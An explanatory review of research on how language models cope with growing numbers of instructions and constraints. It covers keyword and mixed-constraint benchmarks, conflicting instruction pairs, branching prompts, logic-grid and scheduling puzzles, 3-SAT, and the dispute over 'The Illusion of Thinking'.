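The logarithmic term in C(m) grows by 0.43 each time the list doubles in length. The sum adds an amount for each rule that depends on its position in the list, r. Capacity is the number of rules, m, at which C(m) equals the reserve. For GPT-4o mini, it is about 37 or 38 rules, give or take five or six.

This figure is better understood as an index for comparing models than as a forecast of errors. It does not mean that the model gets 5% of replacements wrong when it has 38 rules. According to the same formula, the 38th rule loses only about 2.3 units to the length of the list and 0.6 to its own position, so under ideal conditions the model would almost never get it wrong. The capacity is much lower than this suggests because Kutomanov adds up the position losses of all the rules and subtracts the total from a single reserve.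 So far the index has been measured for only one model, which cost about $6 at list prices. Kutomanov estimates $9,500 for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which can write much longer answers and cost more per token.

The separate effects are more informative than the index. Given eight rules, GPT-4o mini made about half of the replacements correctly when the text had only eight different words, and nearly all of them when it had 64, even though the second text was longer. The same number of rules is therefore much harder to apply when almost every word needs changing. When every word must change, the capacity falls to 18 or 19 rules.

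In about a third of its answers, the model skipped lines, merged them or stopped early. Doubling the length of the text multiplied the odds of these errors by about 11. The number of rules made no difference once Kutomanov accounted for the text's length and the share of words to replace. Some failures that seem to be caused by too many instructions may therefore be due to the length of the answer.

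### Position in the list

Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of the keywords by the error rate for the first third. The ratio was close to 1 in short lists and peaked at around 150 to 200 keywords, where models missed late items noticeably more often than early ones. Above 300 keywords, it fell back to between 1.0 and 1.5 in most cases. They conclude that overloaded models stop favouring early items and miss items throughout the list.

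The ratio falls partly because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. If a model misses 80% of the early keywords, the ratio cannot be higher than 1.25, however strongly the model favours the start of the list.

Kutomanov found a similar advantage for early rules in GPT-4o mini, after shuffling the lists so that difficult words did not collect at one end. Position made almost no difference within the first eight places, which fits Vasileva's finding that it hardly matters with up to twelve constraints. For rules in places 65 to 128, the odds of a correct replacement were about 65% lower than for the first rule. These late rules did worst even though they were closest to the text.

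Putting the most important instructions first in a long list is therefore reasonable for some models, but it isn't a general rule. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included early keywords more often, while two smaller Llama models included late ones more often.

### What might cause the limits

One possible cause is interference between similar items. In an experiment by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov reviews, models read a stream of changing values for several labels and then had to give the latest value for each. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two labels, but its accuracy fell below 5% with 46, even though the input wasn't any longer. The task resembles finding the right rule in a long list. The result also shows that the number of items can affect accuracy independently of prompt length.

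Interference might arise in attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier text when producing the next token. Gong and Zhang trained small models to judge whether an item matched the one n steps earlier. As n grew, attention spread over more of the sequence and performance fell. This is a correlation in small models, and nobody has shown that it explains why large models leave out keywords.

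Another possible explanation is that models have a limited ability to keep track of something that changes as they go. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested this with a single instruction, which was to count the identical letters in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a". They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627.

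The failures were abrupt. Claude Fable 5 was almost always exactly right up to 317 letters and then failed within a narrow range. In 77 models that could run with or without written reasoning, reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens but did not change the median capacity. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help only if a model can match them to a place in the text. A note such as "40 so far" is of little use if the fortieth letter looks like all the others. Reasoning did help most models track objects that swapped places, a task in which the text records every move.

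The study's first version, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026), concluded that models count with a finite set of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers, and can no longer follow rules exactly once those states run out. The internal evidence came mainly from one model, in which the signal for the count disappeared when counting failed. The newer version examined six models and found that a weakened signal survived in their early layers, but the later layers no longer turned it into the right answer. The failure therefore looks more like not using information that is still partly there than like running out of states.

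The first version also reported that reasoning and coding tasks compete with counting for the same limited resource. When Dai and Fan repeated this kind of experiment with two models and better controls, only one of the added tasks in each model lowered the counting capacity by more than the controls did. For one model, even that difference was too small to distinguish from the effect of a longer prompt. The idea that all constraints draw on one general capacity therefore remains a hypothesis. Counting letters tests it only indirectly, because the model has just one rule to follow.

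The limits have also risen at very different rates. Keyword limits rose about tenfold between the 2025 and 2026 models. The median counting capacity rose only 1.6-fold across all the release years that Dai and Fan covered, while the amount of text models could accept grew about 80-fold. If one fixed capacity governed both tasks, their limits should have risen at similar rates.

### Thousands of keywords but only seven mixed constraints

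GPT-5.5 handled thousands of keywords in Arize's test, but in Vasileva's test it met every constraint in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven constraints. The results are compatible, partly because Arize reports the average share of keywords included rather than the share of reports that include them all. A score of 99% on 5,000 keywords still means about 50 misses, which would make the report a failure if every keyword were essential. If misses were independent, a model would need to include each keyword about 99.986% of the time to get all 5,000 into half of its reports.

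Averages cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the 2026 models included all 500 keywords. The type of constraint matters more. A keyword can go almost anywhere in the report, and adding more text cannot undo it. The model can also see in the report which words it has already included. But many of Vasileva's constraints can be broken by any additional sentence, and they were harder to begin with.

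Success with keywords does not predict which model will do better with mixed constraints. Given 5,000 keywords, Gemini 3.1 Pro included far more of them than Claude 4.7 Opus, but its 50% limit in Vasileva's mixed-constraint test was four constraints, compared with six for Claude. Some of the gap in Vasileva's test comes from its token allowances and formatting rules.

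## Constraints that conflict or depend on each other

An instruction to reply in JSON, a strict data format, fixes the layout of the whole answer, so it affects every other rule about headings, lists or opening lines. Adding a keyword to a business report, by contrast, leaves the other keywords in place.

To measure the effect of two constraints on each other, a tester needs three rates: how often a model meets constraint A when it is the only one, how often it meets B when it is the only one, and how often it meets both when they apply together. The measure compares the observed joint rate with the product of the two rates alone:

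interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) · P(B)

A value of zero means that the model handles the pair as well as it would handle two unrelated constraints. A negative value indicates a conflict, and a positive value indicates a synergy, where having both constraints makes them easier to meet.

Anand and Chattaraj calculated the interaction between two instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given one instruction at a time, the model produced valid JSON in every answer and exactly three numbered citations in 90% of answers. If the two results were independent, it would manage both in 1.00 × 0.90, or 90%, of answers. It managed both in only 10%, so the interaction, which is the actual rate minus the expected rate, is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The two instructions don't contradict each other, because the text inside a JSON file can contain citation numbers.

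### A benchmark of stacked instructions

These rates come from a benchmark that Anand and Chattaraj published in August 2026. Its 22 instructions cover format, length, wording, structure, reasoning and content, and each has its own verifier. Software draws between one and twenty instructions at random and attaches them to a request for advice. Each model answered about 300 prompts at each of seven instruction counts. The table shows the per-constraint rates at four of those counts.

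| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

Mathematics problems gave almost the same results. On programming tasks with 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini (44%) did about as well as Sonnet (45%) and Gemini came last (34%), so the ranking of the models depends on the task.

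Anand and Chattaraj then tested all 231 possible pairs. They class 15 as logically impossible. Nine of these involve JSON, because a valid JSON file cannot also contain free-standing headings, bullet points or a bare opening line. Three more are impossible because a ban on capital letters rules out set phrases such as "Summary:". A limit of 50 words also contradicts a minimum of 150.

Of the 216 pairs of constraints that can be satisfied together, Sonnet met 26 significantly less often than its success rates on the separate constraints would predict. That is 12%, which lies outside the 95% confidence interval printed beside it (4.6% to 11.6%). Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that the count depends on the rule for significance. The other two models had 34 and 23 such pairs, so the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate than "roughly one in ten".

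In some of these conflicts, no response satisfied both instructions. Sonnet always wrote exactly five bullet points when given only that instruction, and always included a section listing at least two assumptions when given only that one, but it never did both together. It could have followed both by using two of the five bullets for the assumptions. A plausible explanation is that it wrote its five bullets and then added more for the assumptions.

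Sonnet had about as many significant synergies (42) as conflicts (41, including the impossible pairs). Many of the synergies involve an instruction to name at least two sources, perhaps because a required section gives the model a place to put the sources. However, the verifier for this instruction was the least accurate in the audit and wrongly failed three of 15 sampled answers.

Anand and Chattaraj describe the map of conflicts as reproducible across models, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.28. The 15 impossible pairs probably account for most of that agreement. If they ranked last for two models and all the other pairs were in random order, the correlation would still be about 0.18. The finding that JSON is the main source of conflict is better supported, since it held for all three models.

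### How much of the fall was avoidable

In the benchmark's opening example, GPT-5-mini chose JSON and then failed four of eight instructions. Two of these, a closing summary line and an "Assumptions" heading in Markdown (a simple formatting code), were impossible to follow in JSON. The failures on capital letters and title length were avoidable. The title had to have ten words or fewer, and the verifier treats the first line as the title. The model put all 29 words on one line, but it would probably have passed if it had put the opening bracket on its own line.

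Choosing JSON therefore made two failures unavoidable. Ignoring it would also have caused two, because the answer would have broken the JSON instruction and the capital S in "Summary:" would still have clashed with the ban on capitals. The best possible answer meets six of the eight instructions, and GPT-5-mini met four.

Anand and Chattaraj deliberately left impossible sets in the benchmark because nobody screens real prompts for them, so part of the fall is unavoidable. Any 20 of the 22 instructions include at least one pair that can't both be met, so the joint success rate for sets of 20 must be zero. Based on the list of impossible pairs, a model that always met as many instructions as possible would meet an average of at most about 92% of them in sets of five and 82% in sets of 20. Contradictions can therefore account for about half of Sonnet's fall, a third of Gemini's and less than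 a quarter of GPT-5-mini's.

GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models, but its performance fell the most. Anand and Chattaraj conclude that the growing number of instructions caused this drop, although in their abstract they attribute the overall decline to conflicts between pairs. Prioritizing JSON could explain some of GPT-5-mini's losses, since a model that obeys JSON in a set of 20 instructions can meet at most about 55% of them. But JSON was itself among the instructions that models dropped fastest as the sets grew, so prioritizing it is unlikely to be the main reason.

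### Why another test found almost no interaction

Vasileva found that most pairs of constraints fail almost independently, which seems to contradict this map of conflicts. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two tests chose their constraints. Vasileva screened out impossible sets and also excluded the most disruptive constraints. One excluded constraint required sentence lengths to follow the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. It would have fixed the number, length and order of the sentences, and so clashed with many other constraints. The stacking benchmark has no such filter, so it kept the JSON constraint.

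The two studies also measure different things. Vasileva's φ shows whether two constraints tend to fail in the same answers when both apply, and it ignores how often a model meets each one alone. Suppose a model always meets A and B separately, but meets each in only half its answers when they apply together. If those failures are independent, it meets both in 25% of answers. The interaction is 0.25 − 1.00 = −0.75, a severe conflict, but φ is zero. If the model always meets A and never meets B when both apply, φ is undefined, because neither outcome varies.

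The near-absence of negative φ values is therefore good evidence that models don't often satisfy constraint A but break B in some answers and do the reverse in others. It is only weak evidence against constraints lowering each other's satisfaction rates. Vasileva's per-constraint rates fall as the number of constraints grows, and we can't tell from φ how much of that fall comes from particular combinations.

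The studies' findings are more consistent about where interactions arise. Vasileva grouped the constraints by the feature of the answer they depend on, such as its sentences, its numbers or its document format. The average size of φ was 0.113 within these groups and 0.058 between them. Grouping the constraints by linguistic type made no significant difference. The highest value, 0.517, was for a table and a bulleted list, which both depend on document format. The conflicts involving JSON also come from a shared feature, the layout of the answer.

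Vasileva's average may also hide conflicts that affect only some models, because it uses the median across models for each pair of constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found several such conflicts when it tested seven models with up to 20 constraints on marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. For Qwen3 8B, following the instruction to reply in JSON had a correlation of −0.53 with following the instruction to start with a special marker, a pattern that stood out as specific to that model.

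In nearly all the models that Purpura and colleagues tested, answers that included the required brand keywords were less likely to reach the required readability score (the correlation was −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral). They explain that the keywords are often complex words, which make a text harder to read. Vasileva's test has almost no trade-offs of this kind. Some of the synergies that Purpura and colleagues report are much less convincing. The strongest, 0.87 between a clear purpose and unambiguous language in a small DeepSeek model, is based on only a handful of failures, because the model met each constraint in about 99.9% of answers.

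Researchers still dispute how much of the fall in an ordinary prompt comes from interactions and how much from load alone. Vasileva argues that no choice or arrangement of constraints can prevent the collapse. In the stacking benchmark, however, removing only the JSON instruction would eliminate nine of the 15 impossible pairs. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* attributes part of the fall to "soft" conflicts, pairs that are hard but possible to satisfy together. Its conflict count includes every response that breaks either instruction, so one difficult instruction can raise the count without any conflict. A more direct test would use the pair results to predict the rate for each larger set and measure how much of the fall remained unexplained.

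### What models give up when no answer can satisfy everything

Vasileva also gave the models 444 prompts that were meant to be impossible, to see which constraints they would break. Some contain a direct contradiction, such as a ban on "e" and a requirement to include "telephone". In most of the others, the constraints are impossible to meet only as a set. Vasileva reports that no answer met every constraint, but a separate audit lists six answers that satisfied two supposedly contradictory rules about sentence length. One rule required sentences to alternate between longer and shorter, and the other required each sentence to be longer than the last, but a two-sentence answer can satisfy both if its second sentence is longer.

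The models made similar choices in the direct contradictions. For each constraint, the table compares how often they met it in these contradictions with how often they met it when it was given alone in Vasileva's main test.

| Constraint kept more often | Rate alone | Kept | Constraint given up | Rate alone | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include set words | 98% | 73–100% | Avoid a letter | 47% | 0–7% |
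| Use no digits | 99% | 84–91% | Include numbers with a set total | 49% | 0% |
| Alternate long and short sentences | 87% | 56% | Make each sentence longer | 52% | 7% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 62% | Never repeat a word | 47% | 2% |
| Solve an ordering puzzle about animals with "r" in their names | 65% | 33% | Avoid the letter "r" | 47% | 7% |

Vasileva infers from these choices that models tend to satisfy a requirement to include something concrete over a prohibition on something abstract, but also to satisfy prohibitions over requirements. These two rules conflict when the prohibition is the abstract constraint, as in the "telephone" example. For the last two rows, Vasileva suggests that models keep the constraint that has taken more planning, much as a person might be influenced by sunk costs, though each row rests on only three prompts.

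A simpler explanation, consistent with every row, is that models follow the constraint they satisfy more often when it is given alone. The same is broadly true for prompts with many incompatible constraints. Models obeyed a ban on a single word in 90% to 100% of cases, but met an exact word count in only 2% to 7%. When required words conflicted with a banned letter, adding up to six compatible constraints did not change which constraint the models broke.

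If this explanation is right, whether a model drops a constraint depends on how difficult the constraint is and has little to do with how important it is. The prompts did not rank the constraints, so the experiment does not show whether a stated priority would change the result. But a user who gives no ranking can't count on a model to drop the least important constraint first.

Models sometimes report a conflict. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of AI agents, Qwen3.5-27B received five different settings for one retraining job from five sources. It listed all five and then followed the user's. Other trials in the study measured how often models settled a conflict by choosing one of the options. When the number of instructions rose from two to twelve, this share fell by about 18 percentage points for the Qwen 3.5 family, mostly when the models ran without written reasoning. The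 share rose for Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, but the increases were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Conditions, chains and nesting

The constraints discussed so far all apply from the start. ComplexBench (Wen et al., 2024), a benchmark of 1,150 handwritten prompts, also covers chains of tasks, choices between branches, and nested combinations of these.

A score for such prompts has to reflect the dependencies. Wen and colleagues attach a total of 5,306 yes-or-no questions to the prompts, and an answer passes a question only if it also passes every question that one depends on. In the *Mona Lisa* example, the description must be in Chinese because the painting contains no animals, and the first question is whether the model chose the right branch. An English description fails that question and therefore every other question about the branch. In a chain of tasks, an answer that fails one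 task also fails the questions about the next.

The table gives the share of questions that three of the 15 models passed.

| Structure of the prompt | Average number of constraints | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints that apply together | 4.1 | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| A simple chain of tasks | 4.9 | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| One choice between branches | 2.1 | 82% | 75% | 66% |
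| Choices nested at least three levels deep | 3.8 | 69% | 68% | 48% |
| Choices and chains nested at least three levels deep | 5.3 | 63% | 57% | 48% |

All three models did worse on prompts with a single choice between branches than on the prompts in the first row, even though the branching prompts have about half as many constraints. The number of constraints therefore cannot explain this pattern. The scoring accounts for some of the gap, because a model that follows the wrong branch fails several questions at once. This penalty is reasonable, since following the wrong branch perfectly is of little use. The branching prompts are also more than twice as long. Wen and colleagues suspect that the branches that don't apply distract the models, but they did not test this separately.

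A model can pass a branching prompt by luck. For example, a model that ignores the condition and always writes in Chinese gets the *Mona Lisa* right. Wen and colleagues therefore varied the condition in each prompt, for example by replacing the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse, and counted a success only if the model answered every version correctly. On nested choices, GPT-4 succeeded with 14.9% of these groups. The figure is low partly because an error on any constraint in any version fails the whole group, but a company that relies on a branching rule needs every branch to work.

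Wen and colleagues also split the prompts into steps and had GPT-3.5 carry them out one at a time. Its score fell from 68% to 65%, with the largest drop on the most deeply nested prompts. They suggest that errors in early steps carried over into later ones. All of these results concern models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how current models handle branches.

### Professional tasks with entangled requirements

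ComplexConstraints, which Surge AI released in 2026, applies similar structures to everyday professional work. Surge sells data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that more data could fix. The ComplexConstraints announcement also promotes a companion set of training examples.

The benchmark has 75 expert-written prompts and 1,559 criteria for judging the answers, an average of about 21 per prompt. Surge AI's description of the dataset gives a range of 10 to 40. A model judge applies the criteria. Besides conditions and chains, the prompts contain planning problems, prohibitions, and requirements that a competent professional would recognise without being told. Because these last requirements are unstated, counting the instructions in a prompt does not give the full number of requirements a model must meet.

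In one prompt, the owner of an Indian restaurant needs a weekly staff schedule that meets 18 constraints. Every night shift needs a dishwasher, employees have particular days off, and some cannot prepare pork for religious reasons. Shifts with a trainee need extra dining room staff. Putting a trainee on Friday therefore requires another person that day, who may have been the only one free to wash dishes on Saturday. An assignment can look correct by itself but make the rest of the schedule impossible.

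Another prompt is a request for furniture for a new six-person office, with a total budget of £3,000 and a limit of £500 for each person except the boss. If the boss is one of the six and the other five spend their full allowance, £500 is left for the boss's furniture and for the desk plants, which don't count towards anyone's allowance. Standing desks are a priority, but the money spent on them may be needed to accommodate a colleague's medical needs. The answer also has to be an email to the boss with correct prices and totals.

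When Surge released the benchmark, the best models scored below 40%. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which also carries the company's other rankings, showed much higher scores on 28 November 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 73.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 72.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 70.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.8% |

Ten days earlier, the ranking from Surge AI had GPT-6 Astra in first place and Muse Spark 1.3 in sixth with 64.8%.

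Surge does not explain whether the percentage is the share of responses that meet every criterion or the average share of criteria met. Assuming 21 criteria and unrelated failures, a model scoring 73.7% would need to meet each criterion about 98.5% of the time under the first reading, but would answer only about one prompt in 600 perfectly under the second. The launch score was probably stricter than an average of criteria met. Surge's launch announcement reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, met 57.9% of the criteria on similar tasks before any extra training, and the best models are unlikely to have scored below 40%, as they did at launch, on the same measure. Surge doesn't say whether it has changed the scoring since.

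## Logic and scheduling problems with more and more conditions

In a schedule like Surge AI's restaurant example, filling one shift can make a later shift impossible to fill, and the only remedy is to go back and change the first. Problems like this require search, which means trying a partial answer, following its consequences and undoing it if they lead to a contradiction. An essay with a banned letter requires much less search, because a writer can usually change one word and leave the rest alone.

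Logic grid puzzles make it easy to control how much search is needed. N houses in a row each have M attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. Every value belongs to exactly one house, so the values of one attribute can go in N! different orders (N! is N × (N − 1) × … × 1). With M attributes, there are (N!)^M arrangements. A grid of three houses and three attributes has 6³, or 216, arrangements, while a five-by-five grid has 120⁵, or about 25 billion.

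Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give a three-by-three example. Eric, Peter and Arnold drink milk, water and tea in some order, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
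6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

Clues 2 and 5 tie each drink to a person, which leaves 36 of the 216 arrangements. Clue 4 requires the milk drinker to have a neighbour on the left and so to live in house 2 or 3, which leaves eight. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so Eric is in house 3 and the cook is in house 2, which leaves four. Clue 1 alone allows Arnold two houses, but Eric is in one of them, so Arnold is in house 2 and Peter is in house 1. Clue 3 then makes Eric the photographer and Peter the gardener.

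If clue 6 ruled out house 3 instead, Eric would be in house 2, and the unchanged clue 1 would put Arnold in house 3. The clues interact in the strict sense, because what one implies depends on the others. The solver still doesn't have to guess in this example, because some clue always determines the next step. In harder grids no clue determines it, so the solver has to assume something and check whether it leads to a contradiction.

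### Accuracy as the grid grows

The ZebraLogic benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of 25 sizes from two by two to six by six. To make each puzzle, software starts from a random solution, lists clues that are true of it, and removes clues as long as only one solution remains possible. The puzzles have about ten clues on average.

Lin and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of arrangements and the number of conflicts, meaning how often Z3, a widely used solver program, reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by straightforward deduction, even if its grid is large. The table shows the share of puzzles that each of five models solved completely.

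| Model | Under 1,000 arrangements | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

Only the first two of the five models write out long reasoning before they answer. The comparison slightly favors o1, because Lin and colleagues took the best of its three runs.

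Errors in these grids are far from independent, so compounding small error rates describes the failures poorly. Across all sizes, o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles but filled only 78.7% of the cells correctly. If cells failed independently at that rate, o1 would complete a 16-cell grid about 2% of the time. Larger grids contribute more cells, which explains part of the difference, but the wrong grids must also have had many wrong cells. If the model uses each value once, any wrong grid has at least two wrong cells, because a misplaced value takes another value's house.

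GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles in one attempt. When it made 128 attempts at each puzzle, at least one was correct for 69.1% of all puzzles, but for only 7% of those with the largest grids. Someone still had to pick out the correct attempt. Choosing the one that agreed best with the others raised the score only to about 38%. Asking the model to check its own answer gave 33.0%, and a second check lowered that to 32.1%. A program could pick out the correct attempt immediately, but a solver such as Z3 could also have solved the puzzle itself.

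Longer reasoning made more difference. An early version of o1 wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, ten times as many as GPT-4o. It used roughly 400 tokens per conflict in puzzles with up to 20 conflicts, but its total token use stopped growing beyond 30 conflicts. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model had reached its maximum reasoning capacity.

These scores are now out of date. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* page, which collects results for several models, lists a Qwen3 model from Alibaba at 97.3% and two others at 95% or more, so grids of up to six by six are no longer useful for distinguishing the strongest models. The official leaderboard does not reflect this progress. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, was still first with 91.7% when Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) consulted it in June 2026 for *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*.

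Smaller models still become less accurate as puzzles grow, at least when their answers must be short. With at most 4,096 tokens per answer, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 99% of the smallest grids and 6.5% of the largest. The version trained for long reasoning did worse, with 92% and 0%. The token limit is a more likely cause than the one Skaisgiris and colleagues suspect, which is that extended reasoning confuses the model. They also had the reasoning version translate clues for a solver program, which is easier than solving the puzzle. This approach solved none of the largest ZebraLogic grids with 4,096 tokens, but with 30,720 tokens it solved 54.5% of a new set of much larger grids, from seven by five up to eight by ten. Without the solver, the model solved about 1% of the new set under the same 30,720-token limit.

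### Schedules that need backtracking

In *R-ConstraintBench*, Jain and Wetter (2025) tried to find the point at which scheduling problems become too hard for a model. Both work at Labelbox, which supplies training data to AI developers. Their first set of problems has only precedence constraints, which require one task to finish before another starts. A model can solve these problems without search by repeatedly picking any task whose predecessors are done, because no such choice can block a later one.

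The second set adds downtime for some equipment, an earliest start or a deadline for some tasks, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. A third set uses the same types of constraint in a story about moving a data centre. In every set, the number of precedence constraints rises from 1 to 200, with ten schedules at each level. A solver confirmed that each schedule was possible, and a verifier checked the models' answers.

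Their sample prompt for the move, which has only two server racks, shows why solving the problem requires a search through possible orders. There is one forklift and one convoy, which is unavailable from minute 41 to 88 and from 169 to 203. Rack 2 has to be off its mounting by minute 52, so it must get the forklift first. Both racks are ready when the convoy returns at minute 88. The trip takes 33 minutes for rack 1 and 58 for rack 2, so only one of them can travel before the convoy becomes unavailable again. Sending rack 2 first works, but if rack 1 goes first, rack 2 leaves at minute 203, arrives at 261 and needs 41 minutes for installation, which ends two minutes after its deadline.

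The table shows how many precedence constraints it took before a model's share of valid schedules fell below 70%.

| Model | Precedence only | With downtime, time windows and exclusion | Data-centre move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | over 200 | over 200 | 95 |
| o3 | over 200 | over 200 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | over 200 | 40 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 25 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 39 | 6 | 1 |

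Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro broke down when the three new types were added. GPT-5 and o3 handled that step and declined only in the data-centre version. Jain and Wetter conclude that the models are limited mainly by the interaction between constraints, and much less by long chains of precedence.

The direction of the result is plausible, but the design can't isolate the effect of interaction between constraints. The three types of constraint are added at the same time, so the results don't show which one lowers performance. Some of the drop may also come from the much larger number of constraints. One sample prompt with 12 tasks lists 26 precedence constraints and 49 pairs of tasks that must not overlap. The data-centre version changes the wording, equipment and timings at once, so the cause of o3's decline and Grok 4's improvement is unclear.

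Jain and Wetter also sorted the errors by type. Precedence violations made up 94% of o3's errors, while tasks that wrongly overlapped made up 48% of Grok 4's. They advise choosing a model whose strengths match the constraints in the job. But the constraint a model violates isn't necessarily the one that caused its mistake. For example, after sending rack 1 first, a model could miss the deadline, run the convoy during its downtime or start the installation before rack 2 arrives. The verifier would record a different type of error in each case, even though the same bad choice led to it.

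### When extra constraints make a problem easier

Adding a constraint can also reduce the search. In the rack example, the deadline at minute 52 determines who gets the forklift first, so a solver has one fewer choice to make. Restoring a clue that ZebraLogic's software had removed would usually make the puzzle easier.

Computer scientists know this effect best from 3-SAT, a problem in which each variable must be either true or false. Each constraint, called a clause, gives preferred values for three variables, and at least one of the three preferences must be met. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) turn this into ordering food for a group. Each variable is a dish that the group either orders or leaves out, and each clause is one diner's set of preferences. For example, one diner is satisfied if the order includes nachos or ratatouille,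 or leaves out pie.

A clause fails for just one of the eight combinations of its three variables, so a random clause removes an eighth of the possible assignments. With m random clauses:

average number of solutions = 2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ

This average falls below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable. Large random formulas go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one at a lower ratio, about 4.27. The average is still above 1 there because a few formulas have very many solutions.

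The search is also hardest at the tipping point. With few clauses there are many solutions, and a solver soon finds one. With many clauses a wrong choice leads to a contradiction almost immediately, so the solver can discard whole groups of assignments at once. Near 4.27 there are few solutions or none, yet a solver can build on a wrong choice for a long time before it reaches a contradiction. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) ran a standard solver on formulas with 75 variables, and the number of choices it had to make peaked near this ratio.

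Language models follow this curve only partly. Hazra and colleagues gave five models formulas with up to ten variables and asked for a solution or a statement that none exists. The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two similar models fell to around 10% in the hard region and recovered beyond it, where formulas have more clauses. DeepSeek-R1 did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones, and its written reasoning resembled a search with backtracking. The other models' recovery is only weak evidence that the extra clauses helped them, because the right reply there is nearly always that no solution exists, which a model can give without searching.

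Zhang and colleagues found the opposite tendency in larger formulas. Most of their twelve models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so they scored close to 100% at 3.5 clauses per variable and close to zero at 5 or more. Only GPT-5 called steadily fewer formulas satisfiable as clauses accumulated, and its rate fell later and more gradually than the actual share of satisfiable formulas.

To avoid rewarding such habits, Zhang and colleagues paired each formula that had no solution with a solvable version made by one small edit, such as reversing a single preference or deleting a clause. A model gets credit only if it judges both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but 0% on pairs, where random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5 scored 79% on pairs with 25 variables and 35% with 50, but only about a fifth of its 50-variable runs finished in time.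 The 35% must cover only the formulas it finished, because counting timeouts as failures would have limited the score to about 20%. Most models without long reasoning scored below 20% even with 25 variables.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim about search and language models comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared models that reason at length with versions that answer more directly, using four puzzles of adjustable size. The direct versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had used only part of their 64,000-token allowance. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a fundamental limit on how reasoning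 scales with difficulty.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

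Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by the AI model Claude Opus. Its most damaging objection is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the test counted every answer as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a boat for k people can carry everyone across only if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, so the limit for a boat of three is five pairs. The zero scores above that size are therefore not evidence about the models.

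Lawsen's second objection is that the Tower of Hanoi test measured the length of the answer. At about ten tokens per move, a complete solution for 13 disks no longer fits in 64,000 tokens. Some models also stopped early, and their output said this was to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. However, Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory.

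Output limits cannot explain most of the collapse, as Lawsen concedes in a revised comment. Most models failed before nine disks, and a nine-disk solution takes only 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, and the study concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure. Lawsen's remaining explanation is that models stop before the limit forces them to. Stopping early is still a failure for anyone who needs the full list of moves, but it is different from being unable to work out the next move.

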